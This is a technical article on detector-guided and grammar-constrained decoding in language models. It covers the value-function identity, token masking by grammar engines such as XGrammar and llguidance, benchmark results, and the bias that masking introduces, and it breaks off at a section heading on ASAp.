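# Detector-guided decoding and constrained generation in language models

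## How language models generate text and where a detector can intervene

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It produces a response one piece at a time, so other software can inspect the unfinished response and change what comes next. Developers do this for two main reasons. Some outputs must follow a formal rule. For example, a program that expects JSON, a common text format for data, will fail if a bracket is missing. Other outputs need a property that nobody can write down as a formal rule, such as being free of insults, so developers usually train a classifier to score the text as it grows. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the term constrained generation only for the formal case and calls the other controlled generation. Both are difficult because the requirement applies to the whole response,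 but the software has to act when only part of it exists.

### From logits to text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Real vocabularies hold many thousands of tokens, but suppose one has only four: "yes", "no", "sorry" and END, which marks the end of the response. A user asks whether a museum opens on Mondays. The prefix is the prompt plus any part of the response written so far.

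From the prefix the model computes one number for each token, its logit. Say the logits are 2 for "yes", 1 for "no", 1 for "sorry" and 0 for END. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)), where ℓ(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

This gives 0.53 for "yes", 0.20 each for "no" and "sorry", and 0.07 for END. Decoding turns such probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "yes". Ancestral sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. With either method, the software appends the chosen token to the prefix and the model computes new logits, and this repeats until END is chosen. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

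Most systems adjust the logits or probabilities before sampling a token. A temperature setting divides every logit by a constant. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "yes" to 0.78, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.39. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then renormalise the surviving probabilities, dividing them by their sum so that they add up to 1. A detector adds information about what the tokens mean, which these adjustments do not use.

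### Signal, rule and action

A detector-guided system can be divided into a signal, a rule and an action. The signal is the detector's output for a prefix, such as a parser's result showing that the text can still become valid JSON, or a classifier's estimate of a 0.7 probability that a reply will turn insulting. The rule converts the signal into a decision, for example "intervene above 0.6". The action is the resulting change to the generation, such as ending the reply or deleting the last twenty tokens and trying again. A rule can also work without a threshold, for example by lowering a token's probability in proportion to the classifier's score.

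A good classifier with a badly chosen threshold fails in the same visible way as a bad classifier, and retraining it would be wasted effort. Timing also matters, because the software needs a score for every candidate token before it can influence the choice of the next one, but needs only a single score for the existing text to stop or delete. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which the detector's estimate lags one token behind the truth. All candidates for the next token therefore receive the same score, which makes the detector useless for reweighting them. One step later, the score shows whether the last choice was a good one, so the detector can still guide deletion.

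### Prompting, fine-tuning and filtering

Prompting changes the prefix but not the model or the decoding procedure. It takes little effort, but Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Beyond Tokens* that small changes of wording can change the output a lot. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that a retrained model needs no extra computation at run time but leaves its operator little room to adjust its behaviour afterwards. A separate scoring module can instead steer a model without changing its weights, and the operator can reconfigure the module at any time.

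Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations, does not fit neatly into this scheme. Wang and colleagues classify it separately from decoding, as do Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*. It still belongs with the methods here because a detector can switch it on partway through a response.

The method most closely related to detector-guided decoding is rejection sampling, in which the software lets the model write a complete response, checks it, and if it fails, discards it and starts again. The detector only has to evaluate finished text, and the accepted responses keep the relative probabilities that the model gave them. However, many drafts may be discarded. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of acceptable drafts below 1% in many structured domains,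 which means more than a hundred drafts on average for each usable one. A method that works token by token would ideally produce the same distribution without the discarded drafts, and probability theory shows exactly how to do this.

### The value function and the conditioning identity

Let A be the set of acceptable responses. In the museum example, suppose the program receiving the answer accepts only "yes", "no" and "sorry no", each followed by END. Rejection sampling returns an acceptable response y with probability P(y) / P(A). This target distribution is the base distribution with the unacceptable responses removed and the rest scaled up.

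The value function V(s) is the probability that the response will be acceptable if the base model continues from the prefix s with no intervention. Suppose that the model closes the response with probability 0.2 after "yes" and 0.8 after "no". After "sorry" it writes "no" half the time, and then closes with probability 0.8. The program accepts these closed responses and rejects all other continuations. The values are then 0.2 for "yes", 0.8 for "no" and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "sorry". An immediate END has value 0 because it leaves an empty response, which the program rejects. The value of "yes" is low because of what this model tends to write next, not because the prefix already contains an error. A different model, or the same one at a different temperature, would give the prefix a different value.

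Now take a prefix s and a candidate token v, and write sv for the prefix with v added. Bayes' rule gives the probability of v on the condition that the finished response is acceptable:

P(v | s, A) = P(v | s) × P(A | sv) / P(A | s) = P(v | s) × V(sv) / V(s)

The denominator V(s) is the average of all the candidates' values, weighted by their base probabilities, so dividing by it renormalises the distribution. The new distribution therefore comes from multiplying each next-token probability by the value of the prefix that token would create, then renormalising.

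Multiplying the formula over every token of a complete response y shows that it also gives whole responses the right probability. Each step's numerator V(sv) cancels against the next step's denominator, leaving P(y) × V(y) / V(start), where "start" is the prompt alone. A finished acceptable response has value 1, and V(start) is P(A), so the product equals the target, P(y) / P(A).

In the example, the products are 0.107 for "yes", 0.157 for "no", 0.079 for "sorry" and 0 for END. Their sum, V(start), is 0.343, so rejection sampling would need about three drafts per acceptable answer. Dividing each product by this sum gives the exact sampler's probabilities, which are 0.31 for "yes", 0.46 for "no" and 0.23 for "sorry". The base model favours "yes", but the exact sampler favours "no" because "no" is far more likely to lead to an answer that the program accepts.

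Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, used this factorisation to build a method for controlling attributes such as formality. They stress that their classifier reads a prefix and predicts whether the completed text will have the attribute, regardless of whether the prefix already has it. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove the same identity for grammars and recognise it as a Doob h-transform, a standard construction for conditioning a random process on where it ends up. The identity also holds when acceptability is a matter of degree. Rohatgi and colleagues give each finished response a non-negative weight instead of a yes-or-no label, and define the value of a prefix as the expected weight of the completed response. Sampling with the same multiplication then produces each response with probability proportional to its base probability times its weight.

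### What practical systems compute instead

V can rarely be computed, because its definition sums over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Pachet and Roy (2026) show in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, even when the only requirement is that the text have a fixed length. They construct a model that writes m random bits and reads them as true-or-false settings for the variables of a logical formula. If the settings satisfy the formula, the model ends the text immediately. Otherwise it writes one more token first. Every next-token probability in this model is easy to compute. But the probability that the text ends right after the m bits equals the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2^m, so computing it would also give the number of solutions. Counting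 those solutions is #P-hard, and no efficient algorithm is known for any #P-hard problem.

The proof uses a contrived model. It rules out an exact method that works efficiently for all models, but good estimates may still be possible in particular cases. Some requirements are also easy to meet, such as a fixed opening, which needs no value function because the software starts generation from it. Exact calculation is also feasible for models that summarise the past in a small number of states, but a modern language model's next token can depend on the entire prefix.

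In principle, V can be estimated by brute force, by having the base model generate many continuations from each candidate prefix and counting the successes. With 50 candidates and 100 continuations each, choosing one token takes 5,000 continuations. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) describes a variant that needs less computation. It simulates continuations only for the top-k tokens and uses a different kind of model to avoid writing them out token by token. Most systems replace V with something even simpler. The next table applies the three usual replacements to the first token of the museum example. The learned estimate in the last column comes from an imaginary classifier that gives correct values for "no" and "sorry" but gives "yes" 0.4 and END 0.1.

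| First token | Base probability | True value | Exact | Mask | Filter at 0.3 | Learned estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.53 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.47 |
| no | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| sorry | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| END | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

A mask keeps a token if any valid completion can follow it, however improbable, and forbids it otherwise. In terms of the identity, it replaces every positive value with 1. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) describes the grammar engines XGrammar and Outlines this way. The mask guarantees that no forbidden token appears, but it leaves the probability of "yes" at 0.58, nearly twice what it should be. Alpay and Senturk state that a mask agrees with the target at a given step exactly when all the allowed tokens have the same value. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained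 Resampling* (2024) explains that masking became the default anyway because exact conditioning is intractable even for a requirement such as "the sentence ends with the word dog", while a mask only requires checking which tokens are still allowed.

A threshold filter keeps a token if its value, or an estimate of it, exceeds some cut-off. A mask is in effect a threshold filter with the cut-off at zero. Raising the cut-off to 0.3 removes the risky opening "yes", but also blocks an acceptable answer that begins with it.

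A reweighting rule keeps the form of the identity but replaces V with a learned estimate. Here it comes closer to the target than the mask does, although that depends entirely on the classifier. It still leaves a probability of 0.02 on END, and a classifier that never outputs exactly zero cannot guarantee that the constraint is met, as Yang and Klein concede for their method. Applying a mask after the reweighting restores the guarantee. One intermediate design, described in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), uses the internal state of the parser that the mask already requires as a clue to the value of each allowed token, which takes little extra computation.

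### The available actions

Masks, filters and reweighting all act on the next token's probabilities. Stopping and rollback act on text that already exists, and they do not always sample from the target distribution. If the software returns to the beginning after each failure, rollback is rejection sampling and therefore samples exactly from the target. If it returns only to a midpoint, the tokens before that point keep their base probabilities. For example, a system that never deletes the first word will open with "yes" 53% of the time, where the target is 31%. Rollback alone has no effect under greedy decoding, because the model will write the same tokens again. Steering alters the computation that produces the logits, so it changes the base distribution, and values estimated for the unsteered model no longer strictly apply.

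A developer's options among these depend first on access to the model. Welleck and colleagues report that commercial providers increasingly withhold next-token probabilities for practical and security reasons, and that they run token-level methods themselves and expose a few settings such as temperature. Someone outside the provider may therefore be able to stop a response but not reweight its token probabilities. The table is for detectors that take text as input. A probe needs access to the model's activations for any of the actions listed.

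| Action | Access to the model it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Control over logits before sampling, or a provider's built-in constraint feature | Sets forbidden tokens to probability zero and scales up the rest |
| Reweight | Logits for at least the leading candidates, and control over the draw | Shifts probability among the candidate tokens |
| Stop | The text as it streams out, and a way to end generation | Cuts the response short; earlier tokens stay |
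| Roll back | The ability to resume generation from a chosen prefix | Deletes recent tokens and draws replacements |
| Steer activations | The running model's internal activations | Alters the internal state, and through it the logits of later tokens |

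## Enforcing formats and grammars by masking tokens

In the museum example, the receiving program accepted only three answers, so a developer could list them. Most real formats allow infinitely many outputs, so the developer describes them with a rule instead, and the software uses the rule to determine which tokens are allowed at each step.

### From a written rule to a mask

Developers write these rules in three common notations. A regular expression is a pattern for text, such as `[0-9]+`, which matches one or more digits. A context-free grammar is a set of named rules made of characters and references to other rules. A rule may refer to itself, so a grammar for JSON can define a list as a pair of brackets around values, any of which may be another list. JSON Schema applies only to JSON data. A schema lists the required fields and limits their types, lengths and values.

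A grammar engine then compiles the rule into a form it can check character by character. A regular expression becomes a finite automaton, a fixed set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a character. The automaton follows the matching arrow for each character it reads, and if there is none, the text has broken the rule. Its only memory is its current state, so it cannot check that brackets nested to any depth are all closed.

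A context-free grammar needs a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) builds one from a small automaton for each grammar rule. When one rule refers to another, the engine saves its place on the stack and enters the other rule's automaton. When that rule ends, the engine removes the saved place from the stack and continues from there. Many JSON schemas limit how deeply the data can nest, so a regular expression can describe them, but JSON in general has no such limit and needs a context-free grammar.

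Now the engine can compute the mask. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives a definition that also covers the end of the response. Let x be the response so far, b(v) the characters of token v, and L the set of complete valid outputs. Then:

M(v) = 1 if there is some text y for which x b(v) y is in L, and 0 otherwise

M(END) = 1 if x is already in L, and 0 otherwise

The software sets the logit of every token whose mask value M is 0 to minus infinity and samples from the rest. The engine then advances its automaton over the characters of the chosen token so that it can compute the next mask. An exact engine allows only tokens that leave at least one valid completion, so generation never reaches a dead end.

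### A JSON field worked by hand

Suppose a program needs a person's age as a positive whole number, in the form `{"age":42}` with no spaces. The regular expression is `\{"age":[1-9][0-9]*\}`. The backslashes mark the braces as ordinary characters, and the asterisk means "any number of times, including none". The opening `{"age":` allows no choice. Three states matter after it:

- In state A, a digit from 1 to 9 must come next.
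- In state B, the number has begun, and either another digit or the closing brace may follow.
- In state C, the object is complete and only END may follow.

The table uses a vocabulary of seven tokens and an imaginary model's probabilities in state A.

| Token | Base probability in A | Mask in A | Probability after masking | Mask in B | Mask in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
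| `42` | 0.30 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| `4` | 0.10 | 1 | 0.22 | 1 | 0 |
| `2}` | 0.05 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 |
| `4,` | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `}` | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| END | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The most probable token is a quotation mark, but the mask excludes it because it would begin the age as text, `"42"`. The three remaining tokens had a total probability of 0.45 before renormalisation. If the sampler draws `42`, the automaton reads the 4 and moves to B, then reads the 2 and stays there. The closing brace is now allowed, and if the sampler draws it, the automaton moves to C, where END is the only allowed token.

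The token `2}` spans two grammar symbols, the number and the brace, so the engine runs the automaton over both characters. The token is valid because the 2 leads from A to B and the brace leads from B to C. In the token `4,`, the 4 also leads from A to B, but no arrow for a comma leaves B, so the token is invalid. An engine that checked only the first character would allow it, and no later token could then make the output valid.

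### Why token boundaries cause trouble

Grammars describe characters, but a model's vocabulary comes from training on ordinary text, so its tokens often cross the boundaries between grammar symbols. *LLGuidance* (Moskal, Nori and colleagues) shows this with the string `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}`, which the Llama tokenizer splits into twelve tokens. One of them is `":"`, which closes a field name, adds the colon and opens a text value. Another, `","`, closes that value and opens the next field name. A token can also contain only part of a character, because some characters take up several bytes. XGrammar and llguidance therefore run their automata on bytes.

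Compilers usually split text into words and symbols before they parse it. An engine that works with these units can save time by caching masks for them, but it can also make mistakes. Dong and colleagues report that the grammar mode of Outlines, an early open-source engine, considers only the most recent unit and may misjudge a token that covers several.

The same text can also have several tokenizations. In the example, the model can write 42 as `42` or as `4` followed by a second token that starts with 2. A mask allows both, but models train almost entirely on one standard split per string. If a mask pushes the model into an unusual split, it has to continue from a prefix unlike those in its training data. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a related hazard, using a hypothetical model that is about to answer "89,000" where the format forbids the comma. Once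 the mask blocks the comma, the model may write "890000", which is a valid number but ten times too large.

The boundary between two separately constrained pieces of text also needs special treatment. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, generate programs in short segments, each with its own regular expression. In one of their programs, the first segment ends in an opening parenthesis and the next begins with a brace, but the model's vocabulary has a single token for the pair. Forbidding that token would force the model to split the pair in an unusual way. They use token healing, which lets the last token of a segment match only partially. The software then removes that token, keeps the part that matched, and requires the next token to begin with it, so the model can choose the combined token.

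### How engines compute masks quickly

The obvious way to build a mask is to test every token against the rule. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, and *GRID* (2026) notes that this method parses the whole prefix again for each of them at each step. Moskal and colleagues estimate that an engine has between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds to compute each mask, depending on the model, the processor and the number of simultaneous requests. An engine that stays within this limit adds almost no delay. The mask depends only on earlier tokens, so the main processor can compute it while the graphics processor computes the logits.

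Before generation starts, Outlines turns a JSON schema into a regular expression, builds the automaton, and stores the list of allowed tokens for every state. At run time, the engine only looks up the list for the current state. The preparation can be slow. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, originally relied on Outlines, and its developers found that compiling the automaton for one request held up all the other requests in the same batch. They added XGrammar as an alternative and reported that it reduced the time per output token by up to a factor of five under load.

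XGrammar's stack can grow without limit, so it cannot store a mask for every possible stack, but the top of the stack is enough to decide whether most tokens are valid. Inside a text value, for example, the token `hello` is valid regardless of what surrounds the text. The token `"}` closes the text, so it is valid only if the enclosing rule permits a brace there. XGrammar checks tokens like `hello` in advance and runs the full automaton only for tokens that leave the current rule. With JSON and Llama 3.1's vocabulary, that leaves 1,134 tokens to check at run time. Working out in advance what text can follow each rule reduces the number to 120. In Dong and colleagues' tests, these measures and a simpler automaton cut the average time per mask from 65.8 milliseconds to 0.018.

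llguidance computes its masks during generation. It arranges the vocabulary as a prefix tree, in which tokens with the same opening share a path. Moskal and colleagues illustrate this with twelve tokens, five beginning with "a" and seven with "1", and a rule that allows only digits. One failed check on "a" excludes all five tokens on that branch. A failed check on "e" after "1" excludes `1e`, `1e1` and `1e2` together. Six character checks decide all twelve tokens.

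The tree saves little computation inside a text value, where nearly every token is valid and few branches can be skipped. To speed up masking there, llguidance groups tokens beforehand, such as all those with at most ten ordinary characters, and adds a whole group to the mask when the rule allows every token in it. Masks that benefit from neither technique made up 1.6% of about two million masks in the developers' test but took 24% of the computing time.

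Preparing masks in advance helps only if they can be reused. Software agents often choose among dozens or hundreds of tools, each with its own schema, and the set of available tools changes from one request to the next. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by drawing tools at random from a pool of 1,908 for each of 100 requests. No complete grammar occurred twice, but with 500 tools per request, 95.6% of the smaller structures inside the grammars recurred. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for these smaller structures and computes many other masks only when they are needed during generation.

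The published speeds depend heavily on these conditions:

| Engine | Test conditions | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B, JSON; AMD Ryzen 9 7950X processor | Dong and colleagues | Under 40 microseconds per mask |
| llguidance | MaskBench, a collection of difficult JSON schemas | Moskal and colleagues | About 50 microseconds per mask; 2 milliseconds to start |
| llguidance 1.2.0 | Tool calls; one thread of an AMD EPYC 9654 processor | Li and colleagues, *XGrammar-2* | About 250 or over 1,000 microseconds per token, depending on the tool-call format |
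| XGrammar 0.1.19 | The same tool calls and processor | Li and colleagues, *XGrammar-2* | Over 1,000 milliseconds to compile |
| XGrammar-2 | The same tool calls and processor | Li and colleagues, *XGrammar-2* | About 10 milliseconds to compile |

llguidance looks at least five times slower in the XGrammar-2 tests than in its own developers' tests. The workloads differ, and each team chose the one its engine was built for, so a developer would do better to time the engines on the schemas the application will really use. The effect on a complete system can be much smaller than the effect on the mask. On Llama 3.1 8B, Dong and colleagues measured 6.2 milliseconds per output token without XGrammar and 6.3 with it. For XGrammar-2, the difference from unconstrained generation was at most 6%.

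Grammars more complicated than JSON's, such as those of programming languages, still cause noticeable delays. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reduces the number of tokens an engine has to examine and reports up to 75 times lower latency on batches of requests. Generation with the hardest grammars still takes about 1.2 to 2 times as long as unconstrained generation. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines the conditions for all tokens into one test of the parser's stack, so the time per mask no longer grows with the vocabulary.

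### What JSONSchemaBench measured

A fast engine is of little use if it ignores much of the schema. JSONSchemaBench tests how much of a schema engines enforce, using 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software. They include function signatures, configuration files for the server software Kubernetes, and files from public GitHub repositories, sorted by size. Geng and colleagues compared Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar, the grammar module of the program llama.cpp, and the commercial services of OpenAI and Google. Three of the benchmark's authors also develop llguidance, which the Guidance library is built on.

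The speed tests used Llama 3.1 8B on an A100 graphics processor, one request at a time, and counted only schemas that every engine could process. On function signatures, the unconstrained model took a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token. Outlines and llama.cpp both took about 30, and Outlines needed another 3.5 seconds to compile each schema. Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds, less than the unconstrained model, because it skips generating forced text. In the age example, an engine can insert `{"age":` directly, because no other opening is possible.

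Coverage has two measures, the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error and the share for which its output is valid. The compliance rate is the second divided by the first. The open-source engines all ran with the small model Llama 3.2 1B, and each schema got one generation with greedy decoding. The table gives these shares for medium and hard GitHub schemas.

| Engine | Medium: accepted | Medium: valid output | Medium: compliance | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid output | Hard: compliance |
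|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Guidance | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| llama.cpp | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| XGrammar | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Outlines | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| OpenAI | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

With masking, the best engine roughly tripled the model's success rate on hard schemas, but it still produced valid output for only 41% of them. Outlines failed mostly because it exceeded the time limits of 40 seconds for compiling and another 40 for generation. Other engines accepted schemas that they did not fully enforce. OpenAI's service accepted few schemas, but its output almost always complied with them. Its results are not directly comparable with the others because it used OpenAI's own models.

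A single valid output does not prove that the engine enforced the schema, because the model may have followed it without help. Geng and colleagues therefore also ran the official JSON Schema test suite, which has examples of valid and invalid data for 45 categories of schema features. XGrammar was under-constrained, meaning that it permitted invalid data, at least once in 38 categories, and Guidance in one. Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. The developer sees a compile error before any bad data reaches the program.

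The benchmark also tested how constraints affected accuracy on three reasoning tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. With every engine, accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of the unconstrained model, though some other studies have found that constraints reduced accuracy.

Picard, in *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, later tested the masks themselves. He works for .txt, the company behind the competing engine dotjson. He took 5,047 schemas from JSONSchemaBench, each with a known valid document, and compared the masks of dotjson, llguidance 1.6.1 and XGrammar 0.1.32 at each token of the document. Whenever the engines disagreed about a token, he let an engine that allowed it finish the document. He counted an error against the engines that had rejected the token if the result was valid, and against the engine that had allowed it if the result was invalid.

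| Engine | Schemas it failed to compile | Tokens wrongly rejected | Tokens wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| llguidance | 424 | 1,470,773 | 429 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 90,877 | 3,417,108 |

These numbers are so large partly because one faulty mask can contain thousands of wrong tokens. The test also cannot detect an error that all three engines share. Picard excluded millions of further disagreements, including 3.4 million for dotjson, because he classified them as deliberate design choices, so the zeros depend on his classification. The findings about XGrammar are more convincing because two teams with competing engines, using different methods, both found that XGrammar compiles nearly every schema but leaves many requirements unenforced.

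Wrongly rejected tokens are harder to notice than wrongly accepted ones. The output is still valid JSON, so it passes an ordinary validity check even if the mask has removed the correct answer.

### Constraints that go beyond syntax

Programming languages have rules that a context-free grammar cannot express. `total = price + tax` is grammatical even if `tax` is undefined or contains text instead of a number. A compiler normally detects such errors with static analysis, which examines code without running it but requires a complete program. A masking engine needs the same information while the program is still incomplete.

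Monitor-guided decoding, from Agrawal and colleagues (2023), applies static analysis only after the model has written an object's name and a dot. The analysis determines which fields and functions the object has, and the mask rules out all other names. This removes a common source of invented function names. However, Li, Rahili and Zhao point out that the method can accept a long token that starts with a permitted name but continues with something invalid, the same mistake as allowing `4,` in the age example.

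Mündler and colleagues (2025) developed type-constrained decoding for the programming language TypeScript. It aims to reduce compilation errors by also ruling out code with the wrong types, such as text where a function expects a number. Li, Rahili and Zhao describe the method as using an automaton in which every reachable state can still lead to a valid program. This is the same requirement as in the definition of a mask, except that a valid program must now also have correct types.

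Li, Rahili and Zhao extend the idea to sLua, a small typed language, to generate video-game code with no programmer to correct it. Their parser records the variables in scope and their types, and inserts this information into small grammars for individual constructs. If the next item must be text, for instance, the grammar lists the variables and functions that can produce text at that point. The valid continuations change so often that compiling masks in advance would be wasteful, so the software draws a token from the model, checks it, and draws another only if the check fails. Most tokens pass because modern models usually write correct code. In Li, Rahili and Zhao's test, this method was more than three times as fast as the methods that compile masks in advance.

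Token masks can also guarantee that a program terminates and runs without errors if the language is restricted further. Even then, a new game character may not behave as the designer asked.

### Commercial services and the limits of the guarantee

OpenAI introduced its built-in masking feature, Structured Outputs, in August 2024. The customer supplies a JSON schema and the service constrains the response to it. According to Moskal and colleagues, OpenAI had switched this feature to llguidance by May 2025, which made it faster and able to support a wider range of schemas. Its low acceptance rates in JSONSchemaBench may therefore no longer apply. When the benchmark was run, Google's Gemini accepted 86% of the function signatures but only 8% of the easy GitHub schemas, and less than 1% of the schemas in each of the harder collections. Geng and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that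 both providers were cautious and supported only the features they could enforce reliably.

Alpay and Senturk prove that masked output is valid if generation terminates, meaning that the model reaches END. Services limit the length of a response, and a response that hits the limit is only the beginning of a valid document. If the limit cuts the age example off at `{"age":4`, a standard JSON reader will report an error, but a program that adds the missing brace will record an age of 4 for someone who is 42. The safe course is to check why generation stopped before using the data.

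Whoever writes the schema must decide in advance whether to allow refusals. If the schema permits only an address, the mask will make the model fill in the fields even when it would otherwise decline the request. Moskal and colleagues give a sample grammar that allows either an address object or a sentence beginning "Sorry, I can't help you". This lets the model refuse, but the receiving program must then handle plain text as well as JSON.

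A complete and valid output can still be false. The age schema accepts `{"age":42}` for a person of any age. In Dong and colleagues' tests, XGrammar raised the share of syntactically correct function calls from 62% to 100%, but this does not show whether the calls contained the right values. On the school mathematics problems in JSONSchemaBench, even the best engine reached only 83.8% accuracy with the format constraint.

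## How masking changes the output distribution, and how to correct it

A correct mask guarantees that the output follows the grammar, but it changes how often each valid output appears. In the museum example, the mask nearly doubled the probability of a risky opening. An example with only 32 possible outputs shows the effect on complete responses.

### The 1/17 example

Suppose a model writes strings of five bits and gives all 32 strings the same probability, 1/32. The grammar allows 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. This grammar comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), and *The Parser Already Knows* uses it with equal probabilities. Conditioning on validity should leave the valid strings equally likely, so each of the 17 should have probability 1/17, about 0.059.

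Masking gives a different result. Both 0 and 1 can begin a valid string, so the mask allows both and the model picks each half the time. After an initial 0, the mask forbids every 1, so the model has to write four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore appears with probability 1/2, and each of the other 16 valid strings appears with probability 1/32.

The mask leaves both openings at probability 1/2 because each has at least one valid completion. But without the mask, the model would follow an initial 0 with the four more zeros it needs only 1/16 of the time, while any continuation of an initial 1 is valid. Multiplying each opening's probability by its chance of success gives 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32 for 1. Dividing each by their sum, 17/32, gives the correct probabilities for the two openings among valid outputs, 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1.

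Park and colleagues call this chance of success expected future grammaticality. It is the value function from the conditioning identity, applied to a grammar. They also tried the grammar on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, prompting it for a binary string that ends in 1. About 90% of the model's strings ended in 1 without the grammar, but only 30% did with masking, because so many outputs were 00000.

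### How large the distortion can be

Let α₁, α₂ and so on be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. Masking divides the probability of the chosen token by α at every step, so a complete valid output y appears with probability P(y) / W(y), where W(y) is the product of all the α's along the way. The target is P(y) / P(A), where P(A) is the probability that an unconstrained output is valid. Dividing one by the other gives the distortion:

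masked probability of y / target probability of y = P(A) / W(y)

For 00000, the first α is 1 and the next four are 1/2, so W is 1/16 and the ratio is 17/32 × 16 = 8.5. For the other strings, W is 1 and the ratio is 17/32. Masking therefore favours the outputs for which it removes the most probability.

KL divergence summarises such differences in one number. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y)) over all outputs, and it is zero only if the two are identical. With the target distribution as p and the masked distribution as q, it is 0.47 in this example. Because W is at most 1, this divergence is at most ln(1 / P(A)). This limit is 0.05 if 95% of unconstrained outputs are valid, but rises to 3.0 if only 5% are. A developer can therefore get a rough idea of the risk by sampling a hundred outputs without the mask and counting the valid ones.

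Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* that for any validity rate, some model comes within a constant factor of this limit. The theorem shows only that bad cases exist, although they describe the bias as universal. If the five-bit grammar required the last bit to be 1, half of all strings would be invalid, but masking would still sample the valid ones in the correct proportions.

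Measuring the distortion one step at a time can be misleading. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) uses ln(1/α), the divergence between the masked next-token distribution and the model's own. In the five-bit example, this divergence is zero at the first step, the only step where masking differs from the exact sampler. It is 0.69 at each later step after a 0, where the two match.

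Masking can make a wrong completion much more likely. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete code that computes the rank of a matrix with PyTorch 2.0. Without masking, the model gave a probability of 57% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Masking raised `matrix_power` to 58%. The mask allowed `matrix` because several existing functions start with it, and blocked `rank` only when few sensible continuations were left.

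In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which makes generation faster. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* shows that with a grammar, speculative decoding still samples from the masked distribution, so it does not correct the change that masking causes.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling uses no mask and samples exactly from the target distribution, so it needs no correction, but it may need many drafts. If 5% of drafts are valid, it needs 20 on average, and about a third of requests will still have no valid output after 20 drafts. In the five-bit example, it needs fewer than two on average.

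Length is the main difficulty. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla et al., 2024) considers a model that makes an error with a fixed probability at each token. If that probability is 1%, about 5% of 300-token drafts are valid, and at 600 tokens an average request needs more than 400 drafts. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya et al., 2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote 500 test scripts for the database SQLite, and only two followed the grammar.

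Ye and colleagues apply rejection to masked drafts instead. Their method generates a valid output with the mask, multiplies the α's to get W, and accepts the output with probability W. In the five-bit example, it accepts 00000 one time in 16 and always accepts the other strings, which restores the correct probability of 1/17. It needs as many drafts on average as ordinary rejection sampling, because the acceptance rate is again P(A). Its advantage is that the software can stop after a fixed number of rejections, generate the same number of new drafts, and pick one with probability proportional to W. The user then always gets a valid output, with a bias that shrinks as the limit on rejections rises.

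### Learning from earlier outputs: ASAp

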